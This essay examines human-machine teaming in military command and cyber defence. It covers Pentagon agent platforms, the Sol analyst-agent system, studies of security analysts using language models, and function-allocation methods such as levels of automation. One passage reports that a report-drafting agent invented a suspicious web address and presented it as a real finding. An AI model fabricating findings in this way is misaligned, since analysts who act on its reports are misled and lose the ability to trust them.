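# Human-machine teams in military command: when tasks cannot simply be handed over

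## What a human-machine team in a military headquarters is

A human-machine team is a group of people and software or robots working towards a shared goal, in which each member's work affects the work of the others. In a military headquarters, the people are the officers and analysts who serve a commander, and the machines are increasingly software agents, which are programs that pursue an assigned goal over time without being told each step. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) gives modest examples, such as running a scheduled search or an email campaign on a user's behalf. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for a question, an agent assigned to watch ship traffic in a strait keeps searching and comparing until somebody stops it.

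The usual way to fit such programs into the work is task allocation. Someone divides the work into tasks, each with a recognisable start and result, and assigns each task to a person or a machine, either in advance or while the work is under way. In a handover, one team member passes a task, and responsibility for it, to another. Plenty of headquarters work suits this method. It suits less well the work in which people and agents are all dealing with the same changing problem and need each other's unfinished results, which includes a good deal of what a staff does for its commander.

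### The commander and the staff

No commander can take in everything that bears on a decision. Intelligence changes by the hour, units move and break down, terrain and fuel limit what is possible, and higher headquarters keeps sending decisions of its own. Armies therefore divide the work among a staff, as an article on the future of headquarters in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, explains. Each section of the staff handles part of the information and gives the commander its judgement. Typically one section follows the enemy, another the current operation, and another supplies. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), many of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe the skills that officers practise in the Army's staff exercises, which include sharing information, preparing estimates, recommending what to do, writing and issuing orders, and coordinating the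 units that carry them out.

The basic unit of this work is the running estimate, a section's current assessment of its own area, which the section revises as conditions change. Its value lies in the judgement rather than the data. According to the War on the Rocks article, the Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because their staffs show them unrefined data instead of a conclusion they can use. A good estimate depends on sense-making, the effort to understand a situation well enough to anticipate how it will develop and act, which continues during the briefing.

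Somebody must also reconcile the estimates and take responsibility for what follows. Every new specialty in a headquarters, such as cyber or space, brings expertise and another set of conclusions to reconcile with the rest. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and takes responsibility for it. This is a sensible guide to where software helps, but the two parts may not separate so neatly. An officer who tries to reconcile the supply estimate with the intelligence estimate may discover that one of them is wrong and send it back.

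The two words in "command and control" mean different things. Command is the authority to decide and to direct others, and the responsibility for doing so. Control is checking whether events are following the plan and correcting them when they are not. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2012), an earlier edition of its doctrine, referred to the "art of command" and the "science of control". The 2019 edition defines the two together as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander", according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. Software can do much of the measuring and tracking that control requires, but it cannot be the properly designated commander.

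Commanders exercise control partly through everyday practices. Madison and colleagues describe two kinds of briefing. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent to show that they have understood them. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to do the job. Once the operation begins, a shared display of common data lets several headquarters follow it together. Control fails when such means fail. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, communication problems and the confusion of the battle made it hard for British forces to judge how their own attack was going.

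Mission command is the US Army's approach to command and control, in which commanders state the purpose and the result they want and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. It works only if subordinates understand their commander's intent well enough to act on it when the plan no longer fits the situation.

Staffs need the same understanding. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army on pairing soldiers with AI, observes that the best staffs learn their commander's style and particular needs over time. Little of that knowledge is likely to be written down where a program could read it.

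### Tool or teammate

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts a definition of a human-machine team that requires people and AI systems to collaborate and coordinate to succeed. Buying an agent therefore does not by itself give a headquarters such a team. A soldier may depend heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these are tools, because they have no interdependent part in the work and no understanding to share. People who each report to a superior officer separately and receive orders separately would not count as a team under this definition either. The same is true of a headquarters whose sections never talk to each other, whether or not it uses software.

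Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates because he expects the word to mislead and disappoint users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it plain that the machine serves people's goals and that people stay in control. The committee replies that a team need not consist of equals, so a machine can be a member without having a person's authority or responsibility. It adds that armed forces have long worked with animals. It also concedes that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate must do, but defends the word as a standard for designers to aim at. Shneiderman's concern about expectations is reasonable, but changing the word does not solve the design problem. A planner whose plan depends on an agent's half-finished search still needs to know what the agent is doing, even if it is called a supertool.

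Research on teamwork commonly illustrates this dependence with a piece of music. A soloist sets the tempo alone. When two musicians play the piece as a duet, each has to listen, adjust to the other, and recover when the other stumbles. The notes are the same, so a list of them would not show this difference. Two people who practise the piece in separate rooms are working in parallel, while the duet is joint activity, meaning work that members carry out together and must coordinate as it unfolds.

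Interdependence is the set of relationships through which team members manage what each needs from the other. It can be optional or required. Required, or "hard", interdependence exists when one member cannot do the work properly without another. For example, a pilot who attacks close to friendly troops must learn from someone else where those troops are. Madison and colleagues recount that at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, an A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly struck a Marine unit and caused casualties after communication had broken down between Marine units, ground forces and air support.

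Soft interdependence is help that a team member could do without but is better off having. Suppose an intelligence analyst, looking through new imagery for another purpose, notices that a bridge on tomorrow's supply route seems to be damaged and tells the planner. The planner would have finished the route without this information, but the plan is better because the analyst knew what the planner was working on. A missing hard input tends to be noticed because someone is left waiting or something visibly goes wrong. If the analyst says nothing, nobody notices until the trucks reach the bridge. An office that moves the imagery work to a program can therefore lose this help without anyone deciding to give it up.

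Researchers also distinguish taskwork from teamwork. In the National Academies report, taskwork covers the skills and procedures of the job itself, and teamwork covers what members must know to act together: one another's roles, who depends on whom, and how information should flow. A program can be excellent at searching imagery, which is taskwork, and contribute nothing to teamwork.

### What is in use in late 2026

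The American systems are the best documented, and two of them matter most for headquarters. The more widespread is GenAI.mil, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) opened in December 2025. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) describes the first version as a government edition of Google's Gemini on the department's unclassified network, approved for controlled unclassified information, with a reminder to users to double-check its output. The department has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, also by Lopez, reports that the ChatGPT version is meant for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

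Users of GenAI.mil can also build agents. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that personnel had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). By June they had built hundreds of thousands, and more than 1.6 million people had used the platform, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). In September a top official claimed over 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). These totals cover the whole department and do not separately count users on a commander's staff or agents still in use.

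Evidence that the work gets better is mostly testimony from people with a stake in it. Glassman described a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and came back a week later calling it their best in five years. He did not identify the report, and he doubted that "cold, hard metrics" would capture all the gains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain whose task force built an agent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division said that it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Both accounts may well be accurate, but hours saved measure speed, not whether the staff's work was correct.

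On GenAI.mil, the user decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the workforce that AI "should be your teammate". A model that drafts a memo on request does not meet the National Academies' test, because its work does not depend on what the officer does next. An agent comes much closer when it and the officer work at the same time and adjust to each other's results.

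Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, is closer to that end. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The contractors include Palantir, whose technology underpins the targeting and analysis system Maven, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action and speed up work that now requires manual coordination between systems and teams. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting.

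The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This establishes who holds the authority, but not how much of the thinking has happened before the commander sees anything. A commander who picks from three options makes a real choice, but among possibilities that software assembled. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight but published no results with the announcement. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

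Cyber units are moving the same way. Army Cyber Command is building what its commander calls an "agent workforce", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). China seems to want something similar for its headquarters. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. This account is second-hand, and a procurement document is evidence of what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what its staffs use.

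### Where the list of tasks runs out

Much of the writing on military human-machine teams is about soldiers working with ground robots, or crewed aircraft flying with drones, rather than headquarters staff. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a Geneva study for the Swiss defence department's technology centre, traces the interest in teaming largely to the spread of robots on the battlefield and the wish to keep troops out of danger. A display can show a pilot the position, heading and fuel state of a drone. But a staff or a cyber unit shares an understanding of a situation with its agents, and the state of that understanding is much harder to show on a screen.

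In the older debate about machines at work, people asked how much to automate and ranked the options on scales of levels of automation. In a recent Air Force trial, software drafted courses of action in under a minute, but somebody had already defined and prepared the task. Some staff work comes already defined. For example, an officer can ask GAMECHANGER, CDAO's policy search tool covering more than 50,000 defence documents, which rules apply, then check the answer and move on. The request and the result are clearly defined, and neither the officer nor the tool needs to keep track of the other's progress in between.

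Suppose a staff wants to know whether an enemy brigade is about to cross a river. An agent flags bridging equipment on the move. The analyst remembers that the same brigade exercised there in spring and asks for a comparison, which shows fuel trucks that were absent in spring. Meanwhile, the planner has moved some artillery, so the next enemy movement may be a reaction to that rather than a sign of a crossing. The analyst needs to know what the planner has just done to interpret the new reports correctly, and the agent will search for the wrong thing unless someone redirects it.

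A chart could still accurately record that the agent collected, the analyst assessed and the planner planned, but it would leave out the exchanges that produced the answer. The National Academies committee holds that a team's performance is not the sum of individual performances. A designer who worked from the chart would give the analyst the agent's finished report but no way to see or redirect the search while it ran. The practical question for anyone who builds, tests or oversees such a team is when dividing the work into tasks stops describing what the team does.

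## How analysts and software agents investigate a cyber attack together

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a research institute in Pensacola, watched analysts work before designing Sol, an experimental system in which analysts and software agents examined the same internet traffic at the same time. *Coactive Emergence as a Sensemaking Strategy for Cyber Operations* (Bradshaw, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) describes both the system and the study of analysts. Sol's agents were far simpler than today's and did not use language models, but its designers published in some detail what the analysts and agents needed from each other.

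The analysts work in network operations centres, which are large rooms of workstations with a video wall at the front. They watch an organisation's networks for attacks and for ordinary problems such as power failures. Some follow events as they happen, while others investigate serious incidents in depth. They need to know what an attacker is doing now and may do next, how the attack affects the organisation's mission, and what a given response would achieve.

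### Seven problems in the analysts' work

The researchers read earlier studies, observed workplaces, took part in training exercises, and interviewed analysts in government and private industry. They asked which activities mattered most and which of those caused the most difficulty. They also went back over past cases with analysts, who explained what they had been doing at each stage. The most useful cases were those in which an analyst had reached the limits of their expertise, had needed a workaround, or would have got an unacceptable result by following the accepted procedure. A list of tasks copied from the manual would leave out these difficulties. Finally, the researchers wrote a detailed scenario of a centre that runs around the clock and revised it with practising analysts, who raised requirements and worries, some of which had not come up before.

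From this work they drew seven problems:

1. The analysts' tools did not work as partners. Each program performed its own function, and the analysts had to move data between programs and keep the purpose of the whole effort in mind. They wanted a software teammate that could learn from them and also teach them.
2. Monitoring tools produced far more low-level alerts than anyone could connect with one another.
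3. Emergencies interrupted investigations for hours or days, and analysts wanted something that would keep watching the relevant data in the meantime.
4. Displays showed what was easy to show. One common type became unreadable with more than a few dozen traffic records, and most displays gave little help in anticipating what would happen next.
5. Analysts did not share enough. Some did not realise that a colleague could use what they had found, and others worked around rigid rules about who could see what.
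6. Reports and other routine work took too much time, and knowledge disappeared when an analyst left or a case closed.
7. Future systems would have to run on many kinds of computers, grow with the network, and keep working during an attack.

Bradshaw and colleagues kept notes, drawings and concept maps, but they acknowledge that they did not formally analyze the results. They do not say how many analysts they interviewed or how often each complaint came up. The list is a reasonable set of problems for designers to work on, but it does not show how common each one is.

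Better software might not fix all seven either. At one training exercise, the researchers saw teammates working alone without telling the others at the table which part of which problem they had taken. An analyst who does not know what a colleague is investigating cannot help in the way that the imagery analyst in the earlier example helped the supply planner. The researchers suspected that the field attracts people who like to work alone and that employers often reward them for individual results, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

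### How a hypothesis decides what counts as evidence

Sol's designers took their account of sense-making from the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, whose data/frame theory holds that people always look at a situation through a frame, a set of more or less coherent hypotheses about what is going on. The frame determines which data are of interest and how to interpret them. As data accumulate, the person either adds detail to the current frame or looks for another that explains the data better. The process has no fixed starting point, though a surprise often sets it off. It alternates between explaining what has happened and imagining what may come next.

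An analyst's guess about the cause of an event affects which traffic records she asks for and how she reads them, even when the available records are the same. Suppose she sees hundreds of connection attempts on a server during the night. If she suspects a misconfigured backup program, she will look at the timing, because such a program tends to repeat itself at regular intervals. If she suspects that somebody is probing the server for weaknesses, she will check which services the connections tried and in what order.

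An agent that collects data for the analyst therefore needs access to her current hypothesis, as in the river-crossing example. If it receives its instructions in the morning and delivers a report in the afternoon, it may spend most of the day answering a question she has already dropped.

Klein and his colleagues also conjecture that people might benefit more from systems that help them improve their frames than from systems that generate rival explanations. This is relevant to current products because a language model can produce five plausible explanations of an alert in a few seconds, and the analyst then has to decide among them.

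### The cycle of analysts and agents

Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "coactive emergence" for an investigation in which interpretations and responses develop from the simultaneous, interdependent work of analysts and agents. They took the word "coactive" from their co-author Matt Johnson, whose work on interdependence also led to a design method called interdependence analysis.

Analysts and agents work through a six-step cycle, starting with agents that programmers have already written for common jobs such as tagging traffic. Analysts first describe the attack patterns they know or suspect as policies, which are rules the agents must follow. The agents then tag live traffic that fits the patterns and, where the policies allow it, take action such as changing a system's configuration. Next, they may enrich their findings, for example by suggesting that two sets of suspicious connections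 belong together. Displays show the results with colours and labels as the traffic moves. Analysts agree or disagree with the results, correct the interpretation and consider how to respond. They then redirect the agents by changing policies, creating new agents or extending the line of inquiry.

The paper shows this process as a single loop but cautions that the diagram is misleading, because many people and agents work through the steps on their own schedules. For example, an analyst may be rewriting a policy while agents are still tagging traffic under the old version and a colleague is drawing conclusions from those tags.

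The cycle produces two kinds of discovery. In the simpler kind, called first-order emergence, somebody finds a pattern under the existing rules. An agent tags a scan because it matches a policy, or an analyst looks at the tags and spots another scan that the agents missed. In second-order emergence, somebody changes what counts as a pattern. For example, an analyst may decide that probes spread over a week also amount to a scan, so traffic that had looked harmless becomes evidence of one. In terms of the data/frame theory, the analyst has replaced the frame instead of adding to it.

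Agents can make such changes too. In Sol's design, they may alter their own policies through learning and, if permitted, pass the new ones to other agents. Carvalho, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *A Human-Agent Teamwork Approach to Moving Target Defense Command and Control*, apply the same distinction to a defence that keeps changing a network's configuration so that attackers cannot learn it. A tag's meaning may therefore change from one day to the next. A supervisor who sees twice as many scans this week needs to know whether attackers were more active or the definition of a scan became wider.

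The practical reason for letting analysts change the rules during an investigation is that ordinary software releases are too slow. Attackers change their methods between releases, and new tools change how people work, so they then need different tools. Sol had screens where analysts could redirect running agents, but only in specific instances. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that a general version would have required much more work on those screens.

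### The agents and their rules

Sol analysed NetFlow records, each of which summarised a network connection by giving the source and destination addresses and the type, size and rate of the traffic. One agent converted the records into a usable form and sent them to several tagging agents, which worked in parallel. Watchlist agents marked addresses that appeared on a blacklist of suspect machines or a whitelist of recognised ones. Other agents marked traffic that matched an alert from an intrusion detection system. Attack-pattern agents combined some of these tags into a larger finding. For example, if a message contained oversized packets and was sent to a port used by a database, an agent could label it an SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database.

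The first agent waits until every tagging agent has finished before it passes the results to a shared store. Other agents send data from the store to the analysts' displays and filter out anything a user doesn't have permission to see. Correlation agents work more slowly in the background. They compare current traffic with a log of earlier cases and can alert an analyst that someone else is investigating the same address.

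Much of this pipeline is ordinary task allocation, which suits clearly defined work such as checking a watchlist. Allocating tasks is harder where the pipeline involves people, because the blacklist and the attack patterns come from an ongoing investigation.

The finished labels also make the software's conclusions harder to dispute, because an analyst cannot do so properly without getting back to the records that produced them. Bradshaw and colleagues see a major benefit in letting an analyst read "SQL injection" instead of having to notice the oversized packets, but the label shows only the conclusion. Sol let analysts get back to the records by pausing the display, pointing at a single connection and reading its details.

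Sol had two basic kinds of policy. An authorisation policy permits or forbids an action by an agent in a given context. It might allow an agent to read a server's log but forbid it to disconnect the server. An obligation policy requires an action when something triggers it, or waives such a requirement. In one of the authors' examples, an analyst selects a group of connections on the screen, which triggers an obligation policy to create a new agent to search for related data.

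Obligations also supported teamwork. Some required agents to report their status at suitable intervals, which made their work observable. Others required agents to respond at once when an analyst redirected them, which made them directable, or to act within a set time, which made them more predictable. A program separate from the agents' own code enforced all of these rules, so they applied even if an agent's programmer had forgotten to include them. The designers also planned collective obligations, which would make a group of agents responsible for a job without specifying in advance which agent would do it, but they had not fully implemented these.

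### A denial-of-service attack, moment by moment

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its legitimate users. Bradshaw and colleagues show how such an attack on electricity companies would look in Sol's main display. Each connection travels as a short coloured line from a plane of source addresses at the top to a plane of destination addresses at the bottom. The oldest events are lowest, so an analyst reads the attack from the bottom up. Bradshaw and colleagues describe only what appears on the screen, but how Sol assigns colours shows who would rely on whom.

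The first sign is a yellow flow over Italy. Yellow marks scanners, machines that probe others for weaknesses. These scanners are already on the blacklist, but the machine sending them instructions is not. The analyst relies on the agents to separate the yellow traffic from the rest, and the agents rely on the analysts' unfinished blacklist, so they cannot mark the controlling machine as hostile until somebody adds it.

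The yellow scanners then probe power-company machines on the US west coast. The agents can show what these targets are because the machines are on the whitelist. An analyst may suspect that someone is looking for weak points in the electricity supply. No policy reflects this suspicion yet, so the agents keep tagging under the old rules, and a colleague who looks only at the tags will not know about the suspicion.

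Some of the power-company machines reply to the scanners in Italy, which pass the replies on to a controlling machine in China. The analyst now has reason to look again at the first yellow flow, which seems to be the start of something larger. To do so, she needs the earlier traffic, including traffic to and from unlisted machines. If an agent had cleared away unlisted connections to keep the display tidy, it would have removed this evidence while doing its assigned task correctly.

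Next, a burst of blue lines spreads from one point to many. Blue marks blacklisted bots, which are machines an attacker controls. They are receiving their orders, but the flood has not started. If the analyst waits for an agent to confirm an attack, it will be too late to warn the power companies, so they depend on a conclusion she is still forming. Sol had a prototype for sending such a warning with live views of the traffic, but its defence and response functions did not yet work.

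Then the blue bots attack the power companies, and so do other machines that are not on any blacklist. The agents have no tag for these machines, so the analyst can identify them only because they behave like the blue bots. In another of the report's examples, an analyst selects a group of attacking connections and starts a learning agent, which looks for similar connections and presents them for the analyst to check. The agent finds another power plant that is likely to be attacked next, because two of the attackers are already scanning it and it has the same vulnerabilities as the first.

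By this stage the analyst and the software agents need each other's work. The learning agent cannot begin until the analyst has chosen some examples, and she cannot say how large the attack is until the agent produces its result. If she accepts that result, the tagging agents will have a new pattern to look for.

In another example, attackers target the control systems of power plants through one network port. The analyst wonders whether the original report missed some attackers, widens the search to neighbouring ports and a larger region, and finds more. This raises the question of whether a second electricity company is also a target, and it is. She then has to find out whom to warn, and learns that she needs to reach one local supervisor at the first company and several regional ones at the second. Nobody could have assigned these questions at the start, since each came from the answer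 to the one before.

Both examples come from the system's designers, who naturally chose cases it handles well. The examples show the dependence clearly, but they are not evidence that analysts would work this smoothly with agents during a real attack.

### What the Sol researchers tested

Bradshaw and colleagues say they had not yet had the chance to test their work rigorously in experiments. Practitioners were enthusiastic about Sol, which is encouraging but does not show that they would catch more attacks with it. The empirical work the researchers do report is about how people choose their methods.

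In one series of studies, researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, the University of Notre Dame and the University of Memphis gave people a range of cognitive tests and then set them tasks that allowed several strategies. Most people tried different strategies before settling on one. The test scores were very poor predictors of which strategy a person would prefer, but some did predict how widely people explored and how readily they switched.

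The other source is Tracer FIRE, a three-day government exercise in February 2012. Ten teams of five to eight analysts defended a simulated company network, analysed malicious software and competed for points. A researcher interviewed every team and found nine different strategies among the ten. Some teams gave each problem to the member with the most relevant experience. In others, two or more experienced members led and the rest supported them, while others split into groups of two or three. Most teams changed their approach at least once, either because they understood the competition better or because they wanted a better division of labour.

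The authors conclude that designers should avoid forcing everybody to work in one way. This seems sensible, but their evidence shows only that teams differ, not which arrangement works best, because they do not compare teams' scores by how the teams organised themselves. Neither line of research tested Sol. Sol's designers were still planning controlled experiments when they wrote, and later researchers have put people and agents together in simulated cyber defence games.

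### From rules to language models

Today's analysts are more likely to work with a language model than with anything like Sol. The largest study of how analysts use these models every day comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines what 45 of the company's analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that investigates alerts and decides which indicate a real intrusion. They submitted 3,122 queries, of which 3,090 were usable.

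In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, most typically what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code and similar material. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to understand evidence but make the decisions themselves. Most exchanges were short. Of the conversations with more than one query, three-quarters had only two or three, and active users typically came back after an hour or two. This looks more like consulting a knowledgeable colleague between steps than investigating together.

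The 4% figure measures only how often analysts asked the model for a judgement. They would have had little reason to ask for one when the model had only a fragment of the case, which was often so because it could not see eSentire's internal systems and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential information. Analysts also received judgements they had not requested. When they asked what a command did, the answer often pointed out suspicious behaviour and sometimes recommended what to do next. The researchers analysed the questions systematically but not the answers, so the study does not establish how often the model's judgements influenced analysts.

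Use was also uneven. One analyst submitted about 600 queries, ten were moderate users, and the remaining 34 used the model little. The researchers did not measure whether investigations became faster or more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, classes the study as a preprint from a single organisation that has not yet been replicated. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a longer one that will use two years of data and include the analysts' experiences.

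### An agent that drafts the report

A newer study comes closer to the arrangement Sol's designers had in mind. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent about fourteen months in a university's security operations centre, where two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts. The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small part of it making the final judgement. They therefore built an agent, the Companion, to gather the evidence and draft the report, and left the decision to the analyst.

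The Companion checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, finds which machine on the university's network contacted it, and then identifies the machine and its owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, so the Companion decides what it still needs after each one. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions.

Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets, the records that analysts open for each alert. Three of them handled 100 of these. The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that the analysts filed. The analysts kept at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, and their verdict matched the Companion's on 67%. They kept the recommended action on 69%. On the other 34 tickets they removed it, but usually kept most of the investigation.

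These analysts handed over the gathering of evidence and much of the writing, but they were noticeably less willing to hand over the judgement. When they departed from the agent's assessment, they often had information that the agent lacked. Of the 40 alerts that the Companion labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those involved the same type of network tunnel, a way of making a private machine reachable from the internet. The pattern looks odd in a single alert, but students on a university network set up such tunnels all the time. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any system that the Companion could search.

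When an analyst's verdict matched the Companion's, it is harder to say who made the judgement. The analyst may have reached the same conclusion independently or may have accepted the draft because it looked right. Judging by the published counts, analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. Most alerts are benign, so they may have been right every time. But any missed attack would be among these tickets, and nobody outside the process checked them. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning and so could not judge its accuracy independently.

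The analysts were most suspicious when they could not see where a claim came from. At first the Companion reported its lookups in words, and one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the original pages, and use rose from almost nothing to nearly half of all tickets in the last four weeks. Only three of the tickets date from before the change, and the researchers later revised the standard instructions too, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase. Still, the researchers argue convincingly that the screenshots helped because the model could invent a sentence but could not produce the image.

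The Companion invented a finding at least once, when one of its drafts named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address looked plausible, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from.

Analysts seldom corrected the Companion in conversation, sending it a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for the underlying evidence or a different format. Instead, they rewrote its standing instructions, which set out the order of the searches, when to abandon one, and how to lay out the report. About half of the tickets ran under instructions that an analyst had written, and in those cases analysts kept a typical draft almost unchanged. With the original instructions, they kept about 70% of a typical draft by the paper's measure,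 on which even a report written from scratch scores about 50%. The analysts who liked the Companion best may also have been the ones who rewrote its instructions, so this comparison does not establish that the rewriting caused the difference.

Rewriting the instructions resembles the last step of Sol's cycle, in which analysts change the rules by which agents search. But the rules are now less strict, because a language model may misread an instruction or fail to follow it, whereas a separate program enforced Sol's policies. The Companion's firm limits come from its fixed set of read-only functions, which correspond roughly to Sol's authorisation policies. The Companion has no equally firm counterpart to Sol's obligations.

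Other practitioners set similar limits. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports the views of 25 people in various security roles, most of whom valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting. A majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents, and over-reliance was a central concern. These are opinions about what models should do, and actual use may go further. By the end of the university study, one analyst reported no longer working on tickets without the Companion.

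Mid-course corrections were rare, which counts against the idea that people and agents need each other's unfinished work, at least for most of these tickets. An alert arrives, the agent collects a known set of facts, and the analyst reads the result and decides, which is close to an ordinary handover. But the analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion, and they may have kept the unusual ones for themselves. The tickets also came from first-line triage at one university, which mostly meant separating harmless events from those that needed a closer look. An attack spreading across several power companies would not arrive as a single ticket, and the facts worth collecting would change while the agent was collecting them.

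## Deciding whether a task can be handed over

Before building anything, a designer needs to know which tasks are suitable to hand over, as most of the university's alerts were. Engineering psychologists have studied this problem, usually called function allocation, since the early 1950s, and their methods are still the obvious place to start.

### Comparing people with machines

The best-known method comes from air traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led a group of ten psychologists who planned research for the next generation of American equipment. They needed a way to decide which work should stay with people, so Fitts (1951) listed in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* what people and machines each did better.

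People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, and improvising. They could store large amounts of information for years, recall the relevant part at the right moment, exercise judgement, and reason from particular cases to a general rule. Machines responded faster and applied force more smoothly. They were better at repetitive work, calculation and other reasoning from fixed rules, and doing many things at once. They could also store information briefly and then erase it completely, which people find difficult.

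A designer who follows the list breaks the work into functions and gives each one to whichever side does it better. This can work very well. Fitts points out that the railways had long before given people the job of keeping trains moving and left the job of watching for collisions mainly to automatic machines. People tend to become bored and inattentive when waiting for rare events, so Fitts's group recommended that machines should generally monitor people. Most current plans for software agents do the opposite and have a person check the machine.

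The group was more cautious than the list's later reputation suggests. It compared people only with "present-day machines", called the comparison a starting point, and admitted that some of its statements were little better than informed opinion. It also warned that costs and training matter, and that pilots who rely on automatic landing equipment may lose the skill to land by hand.

Several entries in Fitts's list are now out of date. Software can recognise patterns in images, and the Companion, the agent in the university study, chose each search based on the results of the last one. A language model may also do worse at routine work than the machines Fitts described, because it can answer the same request differently on different days. A designer can update the entries, but the method would still pick the best performer for each function separately, and the performers may need things from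 each other that the list leaves out.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying underwater robots that people controlled from a distance. They did not expect anyone to build a fully automatic robot for such demanding conditions soon, so they described what lay between manual and automatic operation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the scale in its usual condensed form, which has ten levels:

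1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object before it acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
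9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The designer uses this scale to decide how much authority the machine has over a decision. Suppose an agent concludes that an intruder controls a server and recommends disconnecting it. At level 5, the agent waits for an analyst's approval, which is known as having a human in the loop. At level 6, it might disconnect the server after a minute unless the analyst objects. If the analyst is away from her desk, the intruder keeps control of the server at level 5, while at level 6 the agent disconnects it and all its users lose access. Anyone who approves such a system should know which of these will happen.

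Sheridan and Verplank also proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and monitors them. Ideally, the machine finishes its task without further help. Much current language about supervising agents describes the same arrangement.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can then choose a separate level of automation for each type. A single level would hide the differences within a system such as Agent Network, which the Department of War has for commanders. Its agents scan continuously, so it would be highly automated in acquiring information, but it would be at about level 3 for deciding if it shows a commander a few options.

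Experiments suggest that the effects of automation depend strongly on which part of a task it covers, according to the National Academies committee. Software that helps people gather and combine information is likely to be the most useful and the least likely to leave them "out of the loop", losing track of a situation because a machine is handling it. The risk is greatest with software that runs a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but usually not well enough to solve this problem.

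### Changing the allocation during the work

A division of work between people and machines that suits a quiet morning may not suit an attack. Adaptive allocation changes this division during the operation. The designer has to decide what triggers a change, who or what makes it, and how everyone finds out about it. Possible triggers include a fixed schedule, a critical event, a drop in a person's performance, and physiological signs of strain.

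Researchers call automation adaptive when the system changes how much of a task is automated, and adaptable when the person does. In studies reviewed by a National Academies committee, mixing periods of manual and automatic control reduced workload, kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that letting the person decide generally gave better results than letting the system decide, although she considered the evidence limited. But a person may be too busy to change the setting when a change would help most.

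The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a successful example of handing a decision to a machine. It takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The committee notes that the system is credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. The information it needs is largely measurements, such as the aircraft's position and speed and the height of the ground ahead.

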